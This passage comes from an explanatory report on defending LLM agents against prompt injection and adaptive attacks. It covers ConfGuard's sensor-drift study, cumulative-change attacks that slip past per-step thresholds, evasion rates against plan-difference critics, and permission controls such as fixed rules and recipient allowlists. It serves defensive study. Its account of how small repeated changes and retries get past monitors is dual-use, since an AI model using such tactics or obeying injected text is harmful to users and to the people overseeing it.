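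When Shi and colleagues also removed the separate planning and kept only the two checks, the attack success rate stayed at 2.1%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 72% to 56%. The checks provided the security, while replanning with separate tool lists let the agent continue after a block.

### Small changes that add up

A threshold on each step can limit the damage from one change but still allow a lot of damage from many changes. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) demonstrate this in *ConfGuard* with an agent that schedules engine maintenance. A model estimates from sensor readings how many cycles of use an engine has left, and the attacker can alter the readings slightly. The true number of remaining cycles never rises, and it falls by at most one per cycle. ConfGuard compares each new estimate with recent ones it has accepted, and refers the case to a person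 if the new estimate differs too much from them.

ConfGuard is closer to a critic-score threshold than AttriGuard or Tool-Guard is, because it raises a flag when a numerical score crosses a calibrated threshold. But fixed code calculates ConfGuard's score from a physical rule, whereas a critic's score is a language model's judgement.

The attacker in this test knows every threshold. Let *m* be the distance the estimate can move before it breaks the physical rule, and let *τ* be the extra movement that ConfGuard tolerates. Then a single change that avoids a flag can move the estimate by at most

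*m* + *τ*.

Arunkumar and colleagues calculated the effect on 100 simulated jet engines, using 30-cycle windows of readings. One unflagged change could trigger a false order for immediate maintenance in 4.6% of the windows from healthy engines. At the same setting, ConfGuard referred 2.7% of unaltered windows to a person. A rival detector that looks for unusual readings stopped every fixed attack, while ConfGuard let 0.6% cause a false order. But when the attacker knew the thresholds, the rival detector failed on 50% of healthy windows.

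An attacker who made a small change in every window did far better. All the changes passed, because the attacker kept each one within the limit. The reported rate of 0.638 is the share of healthy windows in which the accumulated changes produced a false order for immediate maintenance.

That figure is an upper limit for this kind of attack, because Arunkumar and colleagues assume an ideal attacker who can choose any estimate within reach of the altered sensors and who replans at every window. The harm from this attack is an unnecessary repair. Hiding a failing engine is more dangerous, and attacks with that aim succeeded 22% of the time with or without ConfGuard, because in the other cases the sensor changes could not raise the estimate far enough.

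The attack works because each accepted estimate becomes part of the reference for the next one. A planning pipeline has the same weakness if it compares each revised plan only with the previous version. Suppose the five-step finance plan changes by one step per revision, and the pipeline flags any distance above 0.4. Each revision is 1/5, or 0.2, from the previous version, so it passes. After five revisions, the plan may contain none of its original steps.

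A stricter threshold on each step doesn't help much. In a version of ConfGuard that uses only the last five estimates, reducing the tolerance from 18.2 to 10.8 cycles lowered the persistent attacker's rate from 87% to 78%. It also raised the share of harmless windows referred to a person from 3.0% to 16.5%.

A cumulative check compares the current plan with one that the attacker has not influenced. If the pipeline also measured the distance from the original finance plan, the third revision would have a distance of 0.6 and be flagged. The attacker could still change two steps, so the check limits the total change but doesn't ensure that the plan is safe.

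The original can become out of date, though. When ConfGuard updated its reference only at inspections every 25 cycles, the persistent attacker's rate fell from 64% to 48%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 66%, slightly above the initial 64%, because the old reference no longer matched the engine's normal wear and ConfGuard had to accept a wider range of estimates. A finance plan can also change for good reasons, such as a new request from the director. The pipeline should then take a new reference from the user's confirmed request, not from the latest plan that passed.

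### Evading a check and achieving the attack

In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, an attacker with eight tries evaded the plan-difference threshold in 55% to 61% of cases, depending on the type of attack, and usually on the first try.

Attacks that evaded that check did not always succeed. The attack success rate ranged from 2.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.2% with Claude Opus 4.7, and even the highest rate was well below the evasion rate. If an attack had to evade the check to succeed, at least four in ten of those that evaded it still failed. The planner may have dropped the harmful step, or the critic that works alongside the threshold may have caught it.

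The tests differ too much for their rates to rank the defences:

| Defence | What the attacker knows | Tries | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | The defence, the user's task and the blocked calls | 200 or 500 per case | The agent carries out the attacker's task | 6.6% (9.8% on Llama, 200 tries) |
| Tool-Guard | The defence | Not stated in the main text | The attacker's action enters the agent's run | 0% to 2.1% |
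| ConfGuard, one change | Every threshold and rule | 1 | A healthy window leads to a false maintenance order | 4.6% |
| ConfGuard, repeated changes | Every threshold and rule | One change per window | The same false order | 63.8% |
| Plan-difference threshold | How the agent's own model responds | 8 | The plan passes the check | 55% to 61% |

The rates for AttriGuard, Tool-Guard and the plan-difference threshold come from searches for attacks. A better attacker might find attacks that these searches missed, so AttriGuard's 6.6% may understate the risk. ConfGuard's two rates are calculated for the strongest attacker its assumptions allow. A real attacker would probably achieve less, so the 63.8% may overstate the risk.

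In every case, the researchers who proposed or built the defence also chose the attacker. Most of the agents in the AttriGuard, Tool-Guard and ConfGuard tests ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models might improve the checks, but attackers can use those models too.

### Limits that still work when a check fails

Retry limits work only if the system acts differently after a flag. In one of ConfGuard's tests, the attacker applied the same crude change to the sensors throughout. ConfGuard flagged every attacked engine for human review before the first false maintenance order, but monitoring continued, and 14% of healthy windows still ended in a false order. Pausing monitoring at the first flag until someone had checked the sensors would have prevented those orders.

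An attacker can also trigger flags on purpose, to interrupt work rather than cause a wrong decision. One such attack on ConfGuard's sensors sent 96% of cases to a person. A planning pipeline that halts at every flag could be interrupted in the same way if an attacker can plant text that the critic always flags. If the pipeline instead removed the suspicious document and planned again from trusted material, the employee could continue and the attacker would not get another try with the same document.

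Permission controls limit what an attack can do after it passes the critic. ConfGuard has a second check for prompt injection, a fixed rule that calculates the urgency of maintenance from the sensor estimate and rejects any order that doesn't match. Injected text changed the urgency in 29% of 300 cases when the only protection was the agent's instructions, and in none with the rule. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this zero follows from the design, because no wording can change how a fixed rule works. The result also depends on the sensor readings being sound.

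The rule protects only the urgency of an order. Injections that changed the part number, the technician or the appointment succeeded in 16% of cases with ConfGuard and 18% without it. Adding a separate control to track whether a value came from a retrieved document reduced the success rate to zero, but the combined system referred 24% of those cases to a person.

In the finance pipeline, a developer could keep a list of approved recipients that neither the planner nor the critic can change, and have ordinary code check every email against it. An attacker who got past the critic on the eighth try still could not send the accounts to an address that isn't on the list, but could put false figures in a report to the director.
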